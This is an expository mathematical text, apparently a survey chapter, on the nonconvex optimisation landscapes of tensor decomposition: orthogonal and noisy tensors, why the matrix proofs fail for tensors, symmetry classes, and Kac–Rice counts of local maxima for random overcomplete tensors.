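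The landscape is less rugged than its large number of stationary points suggests. *The Global Topology of Orthogonally Decomposable Tensor Landscapes* (Siu, 2026) computes how the regions above and below each level of f join up as the level changes, and finds that most of the features are shallow. For d = 10 and equal weights, about 92 percent of the stationary points have values of 0.2 or less. Neighbouring minima have the value 0.1, and the pass between them is at 0.111. The components, by contrast, are peaks of height 1, and any path from one to another has to descend to ½.

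### Unequal weights and odd orders

With weights, the objective becomes f(x) = Σλᵢxᵢ⁴, and the proof changes very little. At a stationary point with several nonzero entries, the squares of these entries are proportional to 1/λᵢ. The curvature is 8f(x) in tangent directions that change only these entries and −4f(x) in directions that make other entries nonzero. The local maxima are still exactly ±eᵢ, but their values are now λᵢ, so only the component with the largest weight gives a global maximum.

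For weights 3, 2 and 1, the peaks have heights 3, 2 and 1. Siu's formula puts the highest pass between the peaks of weights λ₁ and λᵢ at λ₁λᵢ/(λ₁ + λᵢ), where λ₁ is the largest weight. Moving from the second peak to the first therefore requires descending from 2 to 1.2, and moving from the third to the first requires descending from 1 to 0.75. The matrix counterpart 3x₁² + 2x₂² + x₃² has no such barriers, since turning from e₂ toward e₁ raises it steadily from 2 to 3. The lighter components are spurious local maxima by the usual definition, but they are harmless because each is one of the vectors we want.

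Tensors of odd order have one local maximum that is not a component. For f(x) = Σxᵢ³, it is the vector with every entry equal to −1/√d. There f equals −1/√d and the curvature is −3/√d in every direction, so gradient ascent can get stuck. We can easily avoid this point by replacing the starting point x with −x if f(x) is negative, which makes the value positive. An ascent method never decreases f, so it cannot then reach this maximum.

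### Finding all the components at once

Since the maxima are perpendicular, one can find them in turn. *Provable ICA with Unknown Gaussian Noise* (2012) describes how to find one local maximum, restrict the function to the subspace perpendicular to it, and repeat. Ge and colleagues observe that methods in practice usually optimise all the components together, and that these joint methods are often more robust to noise.

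For this purpose they minimise the sum of correlations from their experiment,

F(u₁, …, u_d) = Σ T(uᵢ, uᵢ, uⱼ, uⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j,

over unit vectors that need not be perpendicular. In coordinates where the components are the axes, T(u, u, w, w) is the sum over k of u(k)²w(k)², where u(k) is the k-th entry of u. It is never negative, and it is zero only if u and w have no nonzero coordinate in common. For F to be zero, the d candidates must divide the d coordinates among themselves, so each gets exactly one. The minimisers are therefore the components in any order and with any signs, which makes 2ᵈd! equivalent solutions. This number is 8 for d = 2, 48 for d = 3 and about 3.7 billion for d = 10. They are all isolated and all equally good.

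For d = 2 we can write the whole landscape in one line. If the candidates are at angles α and β, then

F = 1 + cos 2α cos 2β.

The objective has 8 minima with value 0, where the candidates are different components, and 8 maxima with value 2, where both are the same component up to sign. It also has 16 saddles with value 1, where each candidate is halfway between two components and the curvatures are 4 and −4.

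Ge and colleagues proved that F is strict saddle, with constants that shrink only polynomially in d, and has no spurious minima. A short argument proves the result without the constants. When all the candidates except uᵢ are fixed, F is a constant plus twice the sum over k of uᵢ(k)² times the load on coordinate k, where the load is the sum of uⱼ(k)² over the other candidates. At a local minimum, uᵢ can therefore have nonzero entries only in coordinates with the smallest load. The loads on the d coordinates add up to d − 1, so the smallest is below 1.

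Now suppose that uᵢ and uⱼ both have a nonzero entry in coordinate k.

- If one of them, say uⱼ, is ±eₖ, it puts a load of 1 on coordinate k, and uᵢ is using a coordinate whose load is not the smallest.
- If both have at least two nonzero entries, uᵢ can shift weight between two of its coordinates at no cost because their loads are equal. The curvature in this direction is zero, but the mixed second derivative with a suitable movement of uⱼ is not. A symmetric 2×2 matrix with a zero on the diagonal and nonzero off-diagonal entries has a negative eigenvalue, so moving both candidates together lowers F.

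Neither case is possible at a local minimum, so no two candidates share a coordinate and F is zero.

The squared reconstruction error has no such guarantee. *Symmetry & Critical Points for Symmetric Tensor Decomposition Problems* (2023) reports that objectives of this type can have third-order saddles, where only the third derivatives reveal a direction of descent, as in x₁² + x₂³ at the origin. Optimisation methods can slow down at these points or mistake them for local minima. This supports what Ge and colleagues suspected about the stalled runs in their experiments, although the 2023 result concerns symmetric tensors in general and their experiments used orthogonal ones.

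Their objective also suits data that arrive one recording at a time. In the ICA example, estimating the gradient from k recordings takes on the order of d³ + d²k operations, without building the tensor. For d = 100 and k = 100, that is about two million operations, while the tensor has a hundred million entries. In a simulation with ten sources and 100 recordings per step, the error levelled off at a small value with a fixed step size and tended to zero with a decreasing one.

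### Noisy tensors

An estimated tensor is the sum of an orthogonal tensor T and an error E, which moves the peaks. Near a stationary point with nonzero curvature, a small extra slope shifts the point by the slope divided by the size of the curvature. At the component eₖ with weight λₖ, the error adds a slope of 4E(eₖ, eₖ, eₖ, v) along v, and the curvature is −4λₖ. The shift along v is therefore about E(eₖ, eₖ, eₖ, v)/λₖ, regardless of the other weights.

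For a matrix M with eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂, we can do the same calculation with the objective xᵀMx on the sphere. The curvature at the top eigenvector, in the direction of the second, is −2(λ₁ − λ₂), so the shift is inversely proportional to the gap between the eigenvalues. If there is no gap, a tiny error can turn the eigenvectors by a large angle. For example, the matrix with rows (1, ε) and (ε, 1) has eigenvectors at 45 degrees to the axes for every nonzero ε.

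Auddy and Yuan (2025) make this comparison rigorous in *On Spectral Learning for Odeco Tensors* ("odeco" is short for orthogonally decomposable). Let ‖E‖ be the largest value that E takes on unit vectors. If the noisy tensor is itself orthogonally decomposable, the sine of the angle between a true component and its counterpart is at most a constant times ‖E‖/λₖ, with no condition on gaps. The standard matrix bound has the gap in place of λₖ.

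For general errors they analyse power iteration, which replaces x by the vector T(x, x, x, ·) and rescales it to length 1. With equal weights and no noise, each step cubes the entries of x before rescaling. Starting from (0.8, 0.6), the ratio of the smaller entry to the larger falls from 0.75 to 0.42, then 0.075, then 0.0004. With noise, power iteration reaches an error of order ‖E‖/λₖ or better if λₖ is at least a constant times ‖E‖ and the sine of the angle between the starting point and the component is at most ¼.

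Finding such a starting point is the hard part. A random unit vector has entries of about 1/√d, so the slope of the signal toward a component is only about 4λ/d^1.5. If the entries of E are independent with variance 1, the slope of the noise in the same direction is of order 4. The signal is larger only if λ is at least of order d^1.5. Once x is near a component, λ only needs to be of order √d, because ‖E‖ is of that order. For d = 100, ignoring constants, λ must be about 1,000 for a random start but only about 10 for a good one.

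Auddy and Yuan narrow this gap by reducing the problem to matrices. They combine T with a random array along two of its indices, which gives a matrix Σgᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ with random coefficients gᵢ. Even if all the weights in T are equal, the gᵢ almost surely differ, so the components can be recovered from the matrix's eigenvectors. They repeat this with many random arrays and keep the one that gives the largest leading singular value. If the components along one of the indices have no large entries, a weight of order d log d is enough for a fourth-order tensor. Apart from the logarithm, this matches a known lower bound for efficient algorithms. For d = 100, it lies between the two figures above.

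*Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions for multi-spiked tensor PCA* (2024) proves that stochastic gradient descent recovers all the perpendicular signal vectors of a noisy order-p tensor in d dimensions from about d^(p−2) samples, or 10,000 for d = 100 and p = 4. If the signal strengths are far enough apart, each candidate converges to its corresponding vector. Otherwise the candidates may recover the vectors in a different order, which *Permutation recovery of spikes in noisy high-dimensional tensor estimation* (2024) examines for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. *Landscape analysis of an improved power method for tensor decomposition* (Kileel, Klock and Pereira, 2021) uses a different objective, whose maximum value is known in advance. It proves that every second-order stationary point with a value above a certain bound lies close to a true component,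 so a user can check the result of a run by its value.

Errors that come from a wrong model are more dangerous than random ones, because they don't average out. Ribot and colleagues study sources that are not fully independent, for example because their volumes rise and fall together. This can add entries such as T₁₁₂₂ = c to the tensor. With two sources of weight 1, the objective at angle θ becomes

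f = 1 + ½(3c − 1) sin²(2θ).

For c below 1/3, the true components are still the maxima. At c = 1/3, f is constant, so it contains no information about them. Above 1/3, they become minima, and the maxima are at 45 degrees, which are equal mixtures of both sources. In simulations with larger tensors, Ribot and colleagues also found spurious local maxima when such entries were moderately large.

Their remedy is to look for perpendicular directions that are stationary, whether or not they are maxima. The true components are stationary for every c. For fourth-order tensors, this condition identifies the components if all the weights are different, but not if the weights are equal, because the pair at 45 degrees is then stationary too.

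## Why the matrix proofs do not carry over to tensors

The proofs of the landscape theorems for PCA, matrix completion and matrix sensing have much in common, but none extends to tensors simply by raising the exponent. Ma attributes this to the isolated optima of tensor problems, which linear-algebra techniques alone cannot handle because such techniques "are intrinsically rotational invariant". According to *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions*, all earlier landscape proofs relied on the spectral structure of their problems, meaning eigenvectors or approximate eigenvectors.

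Taken literally, Ma's claim is too strong. A matrix with distinct eigenvalues has isolated unit eigenvectors, which we can find with linear algebra. The expected PCA objective with unequal noise levels has 2ᴷ isolated optima, and the proof for it uses linear algebra throughout.

Factor rotation is one reason the matrix proofs do not carry over to tensors. If every step of a proof uses U only through UUᵀ, then anything it proves about U also holds for UR, for every orthogonal R. Such a proof can show that UUᵀ = M, but it cannot show that the columns of U are the components of a tensor.

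The matrix proofs use three specific facts: we can list the stationary points, we can align the solution to the current point, and the loss is convex in UUᵀ. Some other nonconvex problems are even more convenient because every stationary point is a global optimum. Moving from matrices to tensors affects each of these properties differently.

### Listing the stationary points

On the unit sphere, the stationary points of xᵀMx are the solutions of Mx = λx. For a fourth-order tensor the same calculation gives

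T(x, x, x, ·) = λx,

a system of d cubic equations. Cartwright and Sturmfels (2010), in *The Number of Eigenvalues of a Tensor*, study the solutions, which mathematicians call eigenvectors of the tensor. If a tensor of order m has finitely many eigenvectors up to rescaling, their number, counting complex solutions and multiplicities, is

1 + (m − 1) + (m − 1)² + … + (m − 1)ᵈ⁻¹.

The number of eigenvectors is d for a matrix and (3ᵈ − 1)/2 for a tensor of order four. For d = 10, that is 10 for the matrix and 29,524 for the tensor.

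The 3ᵈ comes from Bézout's theorem. If we write λ as μ², the system becomes d equations in the d + 1 unknowns x and μ, with every term of degree three. By the theorem, it has 3ᵈ solutions up to rescaling, provided that the number is finite. One is the trivial solution x = 0. The others come in pairs with the same x and opposite values of μ. Cartwright and Sturmfels use a more careful argument that also covers λ = 0.

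The orthogonal tensor with objective x₁⁴ + … + x_d⁴ reaches this number, and all its solutions are real. Each solution is a line through the origin that meets the sphere twice, so there are 59,048 stationary points for d = 10. For other tensors, some solutions may be complex and correspond to no point on the sphere.

The eigenvector proof for PCA needs eigenvectors with different eigenvalues to be perpendicular, and for tensors they need not be. For example, the eigenvectors of x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ are, up to scaling, e₁, e₂, (1, 1) and (1, −1). When scaled to unit length, e₁ has eigenvalue 1 and (1, 1) has eigenvalue ½, but the angle between them is 45 degrees.

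Perpendicularity would not even help. In PCA, if x is a stationary point perpendicular to the top eigenvector v₁, turning x toward v₁ by a small angle t raises xᵀMx by about (λ₁ − λ)t². If x is perpendicular to a component a of an orthogonal tensor, turning toward a gives

f(x) cos⁴t + sin⁴t ≈ f(x) − 2f(x)t² + t⁴.

In a step of size t from x toward a, leaving x lowers the objective by an amount of order t², while approaching a raises it by only t⁴, so the gain does not appear in the Hessian. At (e₁ + e₂)/√2 in three dimensions, the objective therefore falls in the direction of e₃, although e₃ is a global maximum. It rises only toward e₁ and e₂, which overlap with the current point.

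Without orthogonality there is usually no usable list of a tensor's eigenvectors. Hillar and Lim (2009), in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, proved that counting the real eigenvectors of a third-order tensor is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. They turn a graph into a system of quadratic equations whose real solutions correspond to the ways of colouring the graph's points with three colours so that joined points differ. One of their graphs, with four points, becomes 35 equations in 35 unknowns with six real solutions up to scaling, one for each colouring. Adding one more line to the graph eliminates all six.

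Algebraic methods show that overcomplete tensors have exponentially many stationary points, but even a complete count would not determine which of them are local maxima. *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions* notes that these methods seem hard to extend to local maxima.

### Aligning the solution

The aligned proof picks the rotated copy Y of the solution that is closest to U. The overlap matrix UᵀY is then symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, which yields the inequality ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² ≤ 2‖E‖². For a tensor, the only copies available are signed permutations, which reorder the components and flip their signs. Even for the closest of these copies, the overlap matrix may be asymmetric or have negative eigenvalues, and the 45-degree example showed that the inequality can then fail.

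Let the components be e₁ and e₂, and let U be the rotation by 30 degrees, with columns (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87). There are eight copies to choose from. Four of them give overlap matrices such as

(0.87, 0.5; −0.5, 0.87),

which is not symmetric. The other four give matrices such as

(0.5, 0.87; 0.87, −0.5),

which is symmetric but has the eigenvalue −1. No copy gives a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. The same is true for every orthogonal U that is not already a solution, because the overlap matrix is then orthogonal, and the only orthogonal matrix that is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues is the identity.

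We could measure the error with the tensor loss, which is 1.5 in this example and so detects the rotation. But the curvature identity then fails, for a reason unrelated to symmetry. UUᵀ is quadratic in U, so its expansion along Δ stops at ΔΔᵀ, and the gradient controls the one problematic term that remains. Expanding a sum of fourth powers instead gives terms up to fourth order in Δ.

The difficulty already appears when the unknown is a single number u. The matrix loss ½(u² − 1)² and the tensor loss ½(u⁴ − 1)² have the same solutions, 1 and −1, and alignment means choosing the sign. At u = 0 the matrix loss has curvature −2. The second derivative of the tensor loss is 28u⁶ − 12u², which is zero there, so the Hessian gives no descent direction at this local maximum.

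In any dimension, if a column of U is zero, the gradient and curvature of the tensor loss are zero in every direction that changes only that column. At U = 0 this holds for every column, so the squared reconstruction error of a nonzero sum of fourth powers never has the strict saddle property. Restricting the candidate vectors to unit length, as in the objectives for orthogonal tensors, removes these points.

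### Convexity in the product

A matrix loss such as ½‖X − M‖² is convex in X = UUᵀ, and ½‖X − T‖² is also convex in X when X is a sum of fourth powers u⊗u⊗u⊗u. With no limit on the number of terms, these sums also form a convex set. The convexity therefore carries over to tensors, but it is much harder to use because this set is computationally intractable.

A symmetric matrix X has the form UUᵀ exactly when vᵀXv is never negative, and we can check this by computing eigenvalues. For symmetric tensors of order four, nonnegativity does not guarantee the analogous decomposition into fourth powers. In two variables, the polynomial x₁²x₂² is never negative, but it is not a sum of fourth powers (w·x)⁴. It is zero at e₁ and e₂, so every term would have to be zero there, which forces w = 0.

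Hillar and Lim prove that deciding either condition is NP-hard. For sums of fourth powers, they start from the problem of deciding whether a symmetric matrix C can be written as BBᵀ, where B has no negative entries. Place Cᵢⱼ in every position of a tensor whose indices are i, i, j, j in some order, and zeros elsewhere. The tensor is a sum of fourth powers exactly when such a B exists. (The printed proof fills only the positions (i, j, i, j), which does not make the tensor symmetric. Filling all the orders repairs it.)

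Convexity still implies that a local minimum is global if a column of U is zero. Let K be the gradient of the loss with respect to X. Changing the zero column to tv changes the loss by t⁴K(v, v, v, v), up to higher-order terms in t. At a local minimum, K(v, v, v, v) is therefore nonnegative for every v, and the convexity argument for matrices with dependent columns then shows that the minimum is global. For matrices, an algorithm at a point that is not a minimum can find a descent direction from an eigenvector of K. For tensors, it would need a v with K(v, v, v, v) < 0, and deciding whether such a v exists for a general quartic is NP-hard. The absence of spurious minima therefore doesn't provide an efficient algorithm.

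Even the best approximation by a single component is hard. For a symmetric third-order tensor, Hillar and Lim prove this with a formula by Yurii Nesterov. Given a graph, assign a variable xᵢ to each point and a variable yᵢⱼ to each pair of points, and add up xᵢxⱼyᵢⱼ over the pairs that no line joins. On the unit sphere, the largest value of this sum is

√(1 − 1/α) / (3√1.5),

where α is the size of the largest set of points no two of which are joined. For two points, the maximum is 0.19 if they are not joined and 0 if they are. Computing the best single component would thus solve the graph problem that Ahmadi and Zhang used in their hardness result for local minima.

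Hillar and Lim also show that, unless P = NP, no method can approximate the maximum in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. If every symmetric tensor had a benign landscape with constants that shrink only polynomially, noisy gradient methods could approximate it in that time. The PCA theorem holds for every M, but a tensor theorem must therefore assume something about the components, such as orthogonality or randomness.

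### The pass between two isolated optima

In some nonconvex problems, the gradient alone leads to the solution. Ma's example is the generalized linear model, which predicts y as σ(w·x), where σ is a known increasing function such as the S-shaped sigmoid. If w\* is the true parameter vector and L the expected squared error, then ∇L(w)·(w − w\*) is the average over the data of

(σ(w·x) − σ(w\*·x)) · σ′(w·x) · (w·x − w\*·x).

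Because σ is increasing, the first and last factors have the same sign, so the average is never negative. If the data vary in every direction, the average is zero only at w\*. Every step of gradient descent therefore has a component toward w\*, and w\* is the only stationary point.

This cannot happen when an objective has two isolated minima, because under mild conditions there must be another stationary point between them, by the mountain-pass argument.

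1. Since a is isolated, f is strictly larger than f(a) on a small sphere around it, by at least some ε > 0.
2. Every path from a to b crosses this sphere, so its highest point is at least f(a) + ε.
3. Let c be the lowest height that the highest point of a path can have, or come arbitrarily close to having.
4. Suppose there is no stationary point at height c. Then the slope near this height is at least some positive number. Take a path that rises only slightly above c and move its highest parts a short way downhill. The new path stays below c, which contradicts the choice of c.

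So there is a stationary point at height c. It is not a global minimum, because c is greater than f(a).

Step 4 can fail if the path escapes to infinity, as it does for the polynomial by Boumal and colleagues that has two minima and no saddle. Step 4 holds if f grows without limit in every direction, or if the domain is a sphere. For a function with two maxima in a bounded convex region, *Regularity Conditions for Critical Point Convergence* (2025) shows that there is either a third stationary point or a boundary point where the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary.

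The version in *A bisection algorithm for the numerical Mountain Pass* adds that the stationary point is not a local minimum. It need not be a saddle, however. *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018) gives the example

(2 exp(−x² − y²) − 1)(x² + y²),

which has a minimum at the origin and lower values farther out. Between them lies a circle of local maxima with a radius of about 0.56, and there is no saddle.

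If all stationary points of a function are nondegenerate, the number of saddle points is at least the number of minima minus one. *Hilbert's 16th problem. When variational principles meet differential systems* (2014) calls this the generalized mountain-pass lemma. The same bound holds on the sphere with maxima in place of minima, so an orthogonal tensor with d = 10, which has 20 maxima, must have at least 19 other stationary points. It actually has 59,028, so the bound explains why some saddles exist but not why there are so many.

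Connected solutions do not separate matrices from tensors. Ge and colleagues remark that the equivalent solutions of a matrix factorisation M = UUᵀ form a connected set, so there need not be saddles between them, but the set is connected only if U has more columns than the rank of M. With exactly as many columns as the rank, rotations and reflections give two separate pieces. If we fit the number 1 by u₁² + u₂², which uses one extra column, the minima form a circle. The matrix proofs also never needed every stationary point to be a global minimum.

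### Isolated optima with benign landscapes

Isolated optima rule out a tool that works for all the matrix problems, but a landscape may still be benign for some other reason. Rank-one PCA and orthogonal tensors, for example, both have isolated optima and no bad local optima.

The matrix proofs compare a candidate with the nearest rotated copy of the true solution. This works for rank-one PCA, where the only rotated copies of z are z and −z. In tensor decomposition with two or more components, only signed permutations of the components preserve the solution. These are a small part of the rotation group, so the nearest rotated copy need not be a solution.

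Orthogonal tensors need a replacement, and it is possible to construct one that resembles alignment. Let x be a stationary point with f(x) > 0, and let a be the component closest to x, with its sign chosen so that a·x is positive. The stationarity condition is

Σ(aᵢ·x)³aᵢ = f(x)x.

Taking the inner product with a eliminates the other components, because they are perpendicular to a. This leaves (a·x)³ = f(x)(a·x), so (a·x)² = f(x). Substituting this into the curvature formula for the sphere gives a curvature of 8f(x) per unit length in the direction of a. This curvature is positive, so x is not a local maximum unless it equals a.

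This proof uses the direction to the nearest solution and does not list the stationary points. But it relies on the orthogonality of the components where the matrix proof uses the full rotation group. If the components are not orthogonal, the inner product with a also contains the terms (aᵢ·x)³(aᵢ·a), and the equation no longer determines a·x.

### Rotational and discrete symmetry

In the survey *From Symmetry to Geometry*, Zhang and colleagues divide tractable nonconvex problems into those whose objective is unchanged by rotations and those whose objective is unchanged by a discrete set of operations, such as permutations, sign flips or shifts.

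| Problem | Symmetry | Spurious local optima |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Factor rotation | None |
| Phase retrieval with random measurements | Multiplying the signal by a complex number of size 1 | None, for smooth losses with enough measurements |
| Orthogonal tensors of even order | Signed permutations | None |
| Dictionary learning with a square dictionary | Signed permutations | None, with enough random sparse data |
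| Deconvolution of a short pattern | Shifts and sign flips | Some, near shifted and cut-off copies of the pattern |
| Clustering | Permutations | None for two equal, balanced clusters; some in general for more |

The families overlap for matrices with one column, whose only factor rotations are the two signs.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the good cases by saying that the only local minimisers are symmetric copies of the true solution and that "there is negative curvature in directions that break symmetry". The other stationary points are balanced mixtures of several copies. In PCA for the number 1, the point 0 is halfway between the solutions 1 and −1. For M = diag(3, 2, 0), the saddle with columns √3e₁ and 0 is halfway between two solutions whose second columns are √2e₂ and −√2e₂. For a tensor, (e₁ + e₂)/√2 is the average of two components, rescaled to unit length. In each case, moving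 toward one copy and away from the other improves the objective.

The mountain-pass argument explains part of this pattern, since isolated copies must have stationary points between them, but not why there are no other local optima. Zhang and colleagues present the slogans as a pattern that researchers have proved problem by problem.

They also explain why gradient descent tends to be quick on these landscapes. Consider the tensor objective x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴ and a start close to (1, 1, 1)/√3. If x₃ shrinks first, the point passes near the saddle (1, 1, 0)/√2. The escape direction there is (1, −1, 0), which increases x₁ and decreases x₂. Moving in this direction already improved the objective at the start, so any small difference between x₁ and x₂ has been growing since then. In Du and colleagues' exponentially slow example, by contrast, the coordinate needed to escape the next saddle shrinks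 while gradient descent escapes the current one.

Dictionary learning shows how closely problems in the discrete family can resemble each other. The data form a matrix Y = AX, where the columns of A are unknown patterns and X is sparse, so each data point uses only a few patterns. In Zhang and colleagues' simplest version, A is orthogonal and each data point uses one pattern. To find a pattern, they look for a unit vector a that makes aᵀY as sparse as possible. They minimise the sum of h over the entries of aᵀY, where h(u) is ½u² for |u| ≤ λ and λ|u| − ½λ² for larger |u|. In coordinates whose axes are the patterns, h acts on the entries of a.

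For small λ, the stationary points are the vectors with s nonzero entries of equal size, as for the orthogonal tensor. The objective at these points is λ√s − ½sλ². With λ = 0.1, this is 0.095 for s = 1, 0.131 for s = 2 and 0.158 for s = 3, so the objective is lowest at s = 1. The curvature is −λ√s in directions that shift weight among the nonzero entries and 1 − λ√s in directions that make another entry nonzero. The only local minima are therefore the patterns and their negatives. For general sparse data, the proofs show that the expected objective has the same shape and that the sampled gradient and Hessian are close to their expected values.

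Convex methods apply more easily to the matrix problems than to the discrete ones. In the matrix problems, replacing U by X = UUᵀ merges all rotated copies of U into one point and often gives a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. Most of the discrete problems have no simple convex version. For a square dictionary, a reduction to linear programs works only when each data vector of length n combines at most on the order of √n patterns. Sum-of-squares methods, which solve much larger convex problems, do give polynomial-time or nearly polynomial-time algorithms for some variants of dictionary learning and tensor decomposition.

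Symmetry alone does not make a landscape benign, as clustering shows. Suppose we want to place three centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from the points −1, 1, 9, 11, 99 and 101 to their nearest centres. The best centres are 0, 10 and 100, in any order, with a total of 6. But the centres 5, 99 and 101 are also a local minimum, with a total of 104. One centre covers two clusters, and the other two share the third. According to Zhang and colleagues, the spurious minima have this form in general when the clusters are well separated.

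## Random tensors with more components than dimensions: counting the local maxima

A fourth-order tensor in d dimensions can have far more than d components and usually still determines each of them. Such overcomplete tensors arise in unsupervised learning when the hidden representation has more dimensions than the data. The proofs for orthogonal tensors do not cover them. In *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions*, Rong Ge and Tengyu Ma instead assume random components and derive a bound on the average number of local maxima.

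### The theorem

Draw n vectors a₁, …, aₙ independently, each with d independent standard Gaussian entries, and maximise

f(x) = Σ(aᵢ·x)⁴

over unit vectors x. The number of components lies between d^(1+ε) and d^(2−ε) for a small constant ε > 0. Ge and Ma prove that for every constant ζ between 0 and ⅓ and every large enough d, the following holds with high probability. Among the points with f(x) ≥ 3(1 + ζ)n there are exactly 2n local maxima, and each lies close to one of the components or its negative, rescaled to unit length. The distance is of order √(n/d³), up to logarithms.

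For example, let d = 100 and n = 1,000. For a fixed x, each aᵢ·x is a standard Gaussian, whose fourth power averages 3, so the objective is about 3,000 at a random point. In the direction of a₁, the first term alone is about d² = 10,000 and the other 999 terms add about 3,000, for a total of about 13,000. The local maxima are about 0.03 from the components, ignoring constants and logarithms. If n were much larger than d², the contribution of a single component would be small compared with the sum of the others.

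The region above the level still contains exponentially many saddles. Halfway between two components, for example, each of the two contributes about d²/4, so the score is about 8,000, and there is a stationary point nearby. An ascent method can leave these saddles, so noisy gradient ascent finds a component in polynomial time from any start above the level. One can then subtract this component from the tensor and repeat. Earlier results covered only small neighbourhoods of the components, so they required a start with a score of order d².

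### The Kac–Rice formula

If the sphere had finitely many points, the expected number of local maxima would be the sum, over all points, of the probability that the point is a local maximum. On the actual sphere, any given point has probability zero of being stationary, so we need a density instead of a probability.

In one variable, divide the line into cells of width h. Near the centre x of a cell, the slope at y is about f′(x) + f″(x)(y − x). It vanishes somewhere in the cell if f′(x) is within ½h|f″(x)| of zero. The probability of this is about h times the density of f′(x) at zero times the average of |f″(x)| when f′(x) = 0. To count only maxima, we include |f″(x)| in the average only where f″(x) is negative. In several dimensions the determinant of the Hessian takes the place of f″, and the Kac–Rice formula reads

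expected number of local maxima in Z = ∫ E[ |det ∇²f(x)| · 1(no positive curvature) | ∇f(x) = 0 ] · pₓ(0) dx.

The integral is over the region Z. 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and pₓ(0) is the density of the gradient at x, evaluated at zero.

We can test the formula on the circle with f(θ) = g₁ cos 3θ + g₂ sin 3θ, where g₁ and g₂ are independent standard Gaussians. This function always has three maxima. At each θ, the slope is Gaussian with standard deviation 3, so its density at zero is 1/(3√(2π)). The second derivative is −9f(θ), which is independent of the slope and has standard deviation 9, so the average of max(−f″, 0) is 9/√(2π). The product is 3/(2π), and multiplying by the circle's length, 2π, gives 3.

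The integrand in this example is the same at every θ, and the same is true of the integrand Ge and Ma use for tensors. Rotating x changes the score for a particular tensor. But the components are Gaussian vectors, which are equally likely to point in any direction, so the distribution of the random tensor is rotationally invariant. The joint distribution of the score, the gradient and the Hessian is therefore the same at every x, and the integral equals the surface area of the sphere times a single expectation.

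To write it down, split each component into its part along x, the number αᵢ = aᵢ·x, and its part bᵢ perpendicular to x. These are independent and Gaussian. Dividing f by 4 to simplify the constants, we get

gradient = Σαᵢ³bᵢ,

curvature along v = 3Σαᵢ²(bᵢ·v)² − Σαᵢ⁴.

Since (bᵢ·v)² averages 1, the average curvature is about −q, where q = Σαᵢ⁴ − 3Σαᵢ². At a typical point both terms of q are about 3n, so q is small compared with n. Some curvatures are then positive and others negative, so the point is not a local maximum. All the curvatures can be negative only if q is large.

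### Away from the components

Ge and Ma can lower the level used above to 3n + γ√(nd), where γ is a constant. They divide the points above this new level into those with a large overlap with some component, meaning (aᵢ·x)² > δd for a small constant δ, and the rest. They show that the expected number of local maxima among the rest is at most 2^(−d/2), about 10⁻¹⁵ for d = 100.

By Markov's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative count is at least 1 is at most E[count]. Since the count is a whole number, it is zero with probability at least 1 − 2^(−d/2). An upper bound on the integral is therefore enough. Evaluating the integral exactly would be nearly impossible, because the eigenvalues of this Hessian have no known formula.

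The average must exclude rare tensors that could have enough local maxima to dominate it. Ge and Ma count only tensors whose components satisfy three conditions that hold with probability at least 1 − d⁻¹⁰. One condition is that Σ(aᵢ·x)² stays within 3√(nd) of n for every unit x. This implies that at every point above the level, q is at least (γ − 9)√(nd).

A rough calculation shows why a level of this form works. Write q = u√(nd), and ignore factors that are not exponential in d.

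- The surface area of the sphere is about (2πe/d)^(d/2).
- Given the αᵢ, the gradient is Gaussian with variance Σαᵢ⁶ ≈ 15n in each direction, so its density at zero is about (30πn)^(−d/2).
- If no curvature is positive, the determinant is at most the average downward curvature to the power d − 1, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. This is about (u√(nd))^d.
- At a given point, q is a sum of n independent terms with variance 42, so it reaches u√(nd) with probability of about e^(−u²d/84).

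Multiplying the four factors gives (0.18u²e^(−u²/42))^(d/2). For u = 6.5 the number in the brackets is 2.8, so the bound grows exponentially in d and is too large to be useful. For u = 15 it is 0.19, so the bound is exponentially small in d.

The last factor is too optimistic when a single αₖ is very large. The fourth power of a Gaussian number has a heavy tail, and raising q to the power d magnifies even exponentially unlikely values. Ge and Ma treat this case separately, using the fact that such a point is very unlikely to be a local maximum. Turning x toward aₖ adds about 3αₖ²d to the curvature, which far exceeds the opposing term αₖ⁴ because αₖ² is at most δd. The objective therefore rises toward aₖ unless the other components produce a large downward curvature in the same direction.

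### Near the components

In the remaining region, the theorem asserts an exact, nonzero number of local maxima, which the average count cannot establish. Ge and Ma therefore examine the gradient and Hessian directly. Only a few components can have a large overlap with the same x, and these dominate both the gradient and the Hessian.

If x overlaps about equally with two components, it is near a saddle like the one halfway between them, and the curvature is positive in the direction that leads towards one component and away from the other. Every local maximum in the region must therefore have a cosine of at least 0.99 with a single component. The map that sends x to the rescaled vector Σ(aᵢ·x)³aᵢ takes the set of points this close to a given component into itself, so by a fixed-point theorem the set contains a stationary point. The objective curves downwards in every direction throughout the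 set, so this stationary point is the only one there and is a local maximum. Each of the n components and its negative has one such maximum nearby, so the region contains 2n local maxima.

### Below the level, where a random start lies

The theorem does not cover random starting points. A random point's score has mean 3n and standard deviation about 9.8√n, while the lower of the two levels is 3n + γ√(nd), so for large d a random start almost never reaches it. The theorem leaves open whether there are bad local maxima between a typical random start's score and that level.

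The constant γ also matters at moderate sizes. Ge and Ma do not compute it, but if it were 24, the level for d = 100 and n = 1,000 would be about 10,600, not far below the objective's value of 13,000 at a component.

Ge and Ma conjectured that a constant number of gradient steps from a random start, each with the best step size, reaches the level. They based this on the first step, which gains a constant times √(nd). When n is much larger than d but much smaller than d², this constant is about 6.4, and the best first step turns x by about 38 degrees. The conjecture relies on the next few steps gaining similar amounts.

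Several papers had suggested that tensor power iteration finds a component within a number of steps proportional to log d. Wu and Zhou (2022), in *Lower Bounds for the Convergence of Tensor Power Iteration*, refuted this for d^1.5 ≪ n ≪ d². From a random starting point, power iteration needs at least about n^(2/3)/d steps, up to a logarithmic factor, to overlap substantially with any component.

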